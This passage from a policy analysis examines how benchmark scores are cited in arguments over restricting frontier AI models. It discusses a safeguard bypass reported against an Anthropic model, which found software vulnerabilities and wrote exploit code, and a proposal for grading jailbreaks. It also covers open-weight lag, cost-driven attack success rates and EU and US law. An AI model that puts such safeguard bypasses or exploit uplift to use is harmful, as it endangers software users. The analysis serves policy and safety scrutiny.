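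The reading favours whoever wants to ship quickly, and it suits a company with a frequent release schedule especially well.

### "Rivals already match it, so holding back achieves nothing"

Anthropic made this argument about the Amazon report. It ran the same vulnerability tasks on less capable models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. In the one case where Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

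This is a much better comparison than two similar scores on a coding benchmark, because it concerns the behaviour that worried the government. But the tasks in the report show only the minimum that the bypass could unlock, and a more determined attacker might have got more out of it than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic, which needed the order lifted, responds that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and that government testers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

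The company has since proposed that the industry grade jailbreaks on four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily people could find the technique. Such a standard would make the comparison with rivals routine, whereas in June the company made it as an emergency defence.

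Coding scores are sometimes used to argue that releasing a model adds little risk because rival models score just as well. This argument fails most often because the benchmark is saturated, so the leading models get similar scores even if their abilities differ. It also assumes that the rivals are as easy to misuse, but an equally skilled rival gives an attacker little help if it has strong safeguards or is sold only to vetted customers. Finally, it assumes that one more such model makes no difference, which is more plausible for the tenth than for the second.

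### Applying it to open-weight models

Open-weight models are the strongest case for the argument. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anybody can download a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it afterwards. If an open-weight model already matches a closed one, restricting the closed one protects very little.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Recent models have gained 14 to 16 points a year on its index, so a four-month lag is worth about 5 points. What that looks like on a benchmark depends on how close the benchmark is to saturation. On one with a slope of 0.2 in Epoch AI's formula, 5 points of ability divide the odds of success by 2.7:

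| Closed model's score | Score of a model four months behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 98% | 95% | 3 points |

The same four-month lag looks like a serious deficit on the harder tests and a tie on the easy one. An advocate can therefore make open models appear to have caught up by choosing an old benchmark. Contamination can also shrink the gap in scores if open-weight developers have trained on more of the public tasks than closed developers have.

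Epoch AI's figure covers general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute has made a separate estimate for cyber skills alone, which is a better guide to whether a model should be restricted because of cyberattacks. The two estimates could differ, as the contrast between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggests. Open-weight models could be closer to the frontier at writing patches than at writing exploits, or the other way round.

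Holding back a model is useful even if open-weight models catch up in four months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders in April. If an open-weight equal arrived in August, software makers could by then have fixed many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The delay is less useful if patches are slow to reach users or if defenders can't get access to the model. This argument supports only a temporary restriction. Anthropic was selling a public model of this class nine weeks later, with safeguards it could update.

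Several parties benefit from particular interpretations of the lag between open-weight and closed models. A closed developer can cite a short lag to oppose limits on its own models, then cite the danger of open weights to seek limits on cheaper competitors. Open-weight developers benefit if people think their models are nearly as good as closed ones, but not if people think they are nearly as dangerous.

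### "Scores have levelled off, so there is no urgency"

When benchmark scores stop rising, it can mean that models have stopped improving or that the test can't measure further improvement. Scores on SWE-bench Verified looked nearly flat at the end of 2025, partly because some of its tasks were faulty, but the best score rose another 14 points over the next six months.

The safety tests show the same pattern. Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench, so that benchmark can't show any progress from April 2026 onwards. Over the same months, models were finding flaws in browsers that years of expert review had missed.

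In a more recent example, neither GPT-6.2 model improved on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, but OpenAI rates both Critical for cyberattack.

Falling prices can raise the danger even when ability has stopped rising. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, which is 68% less. If both models use the same number of tokens, a budget that paid for one attempt now pays for three. An attack that works 10% of the time would then succeed at least once 27% of the time. Defenders get the same discount, but pass rates on single attempts don't reflect its effect.

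The claim that there is no urgency would need evidence of steady costs and a flat trend on several unsaturated tests that use the same harness and version throughout. Epoch AI's index comes closest to meeting that standard, and it was still rising at its usual pace in September. Talk of a plateau benefits companies that want fewer rules and commentators who have predicted one, while talk of continued progress benefits developers raising money.

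### What the law asks for

Most of the law on this subject treats benchmark results as one piece of evidence among several. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on seven criteria listed in Annex XIII. One criterion covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. Others include the amount of training data, the computing power used for training, and the number of business and individual users.

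The EU AI Act defines the capabilities that matter as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer that tells the US government it is only level with its competitors therefore gives the European Commission a reason to regulate it. A developer can also try to show that a model over the Act's computing threshold doesn't pose systemic risk. That gives it a motive to present low scores, and makes weak elicitation a legal problem as well as a scientific one.

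Once a model is in the group, its developer has to evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the Code's safety chapter, evaluations should be valid and reproducible, evaluators should bring out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and in most cases independent outsiders should test the model too.

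The Code also allows a stricter version of the argument that a small gain is safe. It relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date benchmarks for the specific risk. The developer must also have no reason to expect new kinds of harm and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. A general coding score wouldn't meet the benchmark condition for cyberattack risk, and a 66-task benchmark would almost always have too large a margin of error.

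American states require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an outside audit, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban could apply to a developer that cited a test it knew to be faulty as proof of safety. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates large developers' safety practices.

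In the strongest federal action of the year, the Commerce Department used export controls, a power designed for goods and technology with military uses. It acted within days of a single report from a private company, and its decision didn't depend on any test threshold. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models so that officials can run their own tests before release. It also wants binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer, which would protect it from another sudden order and put its competitors under the same obligations.
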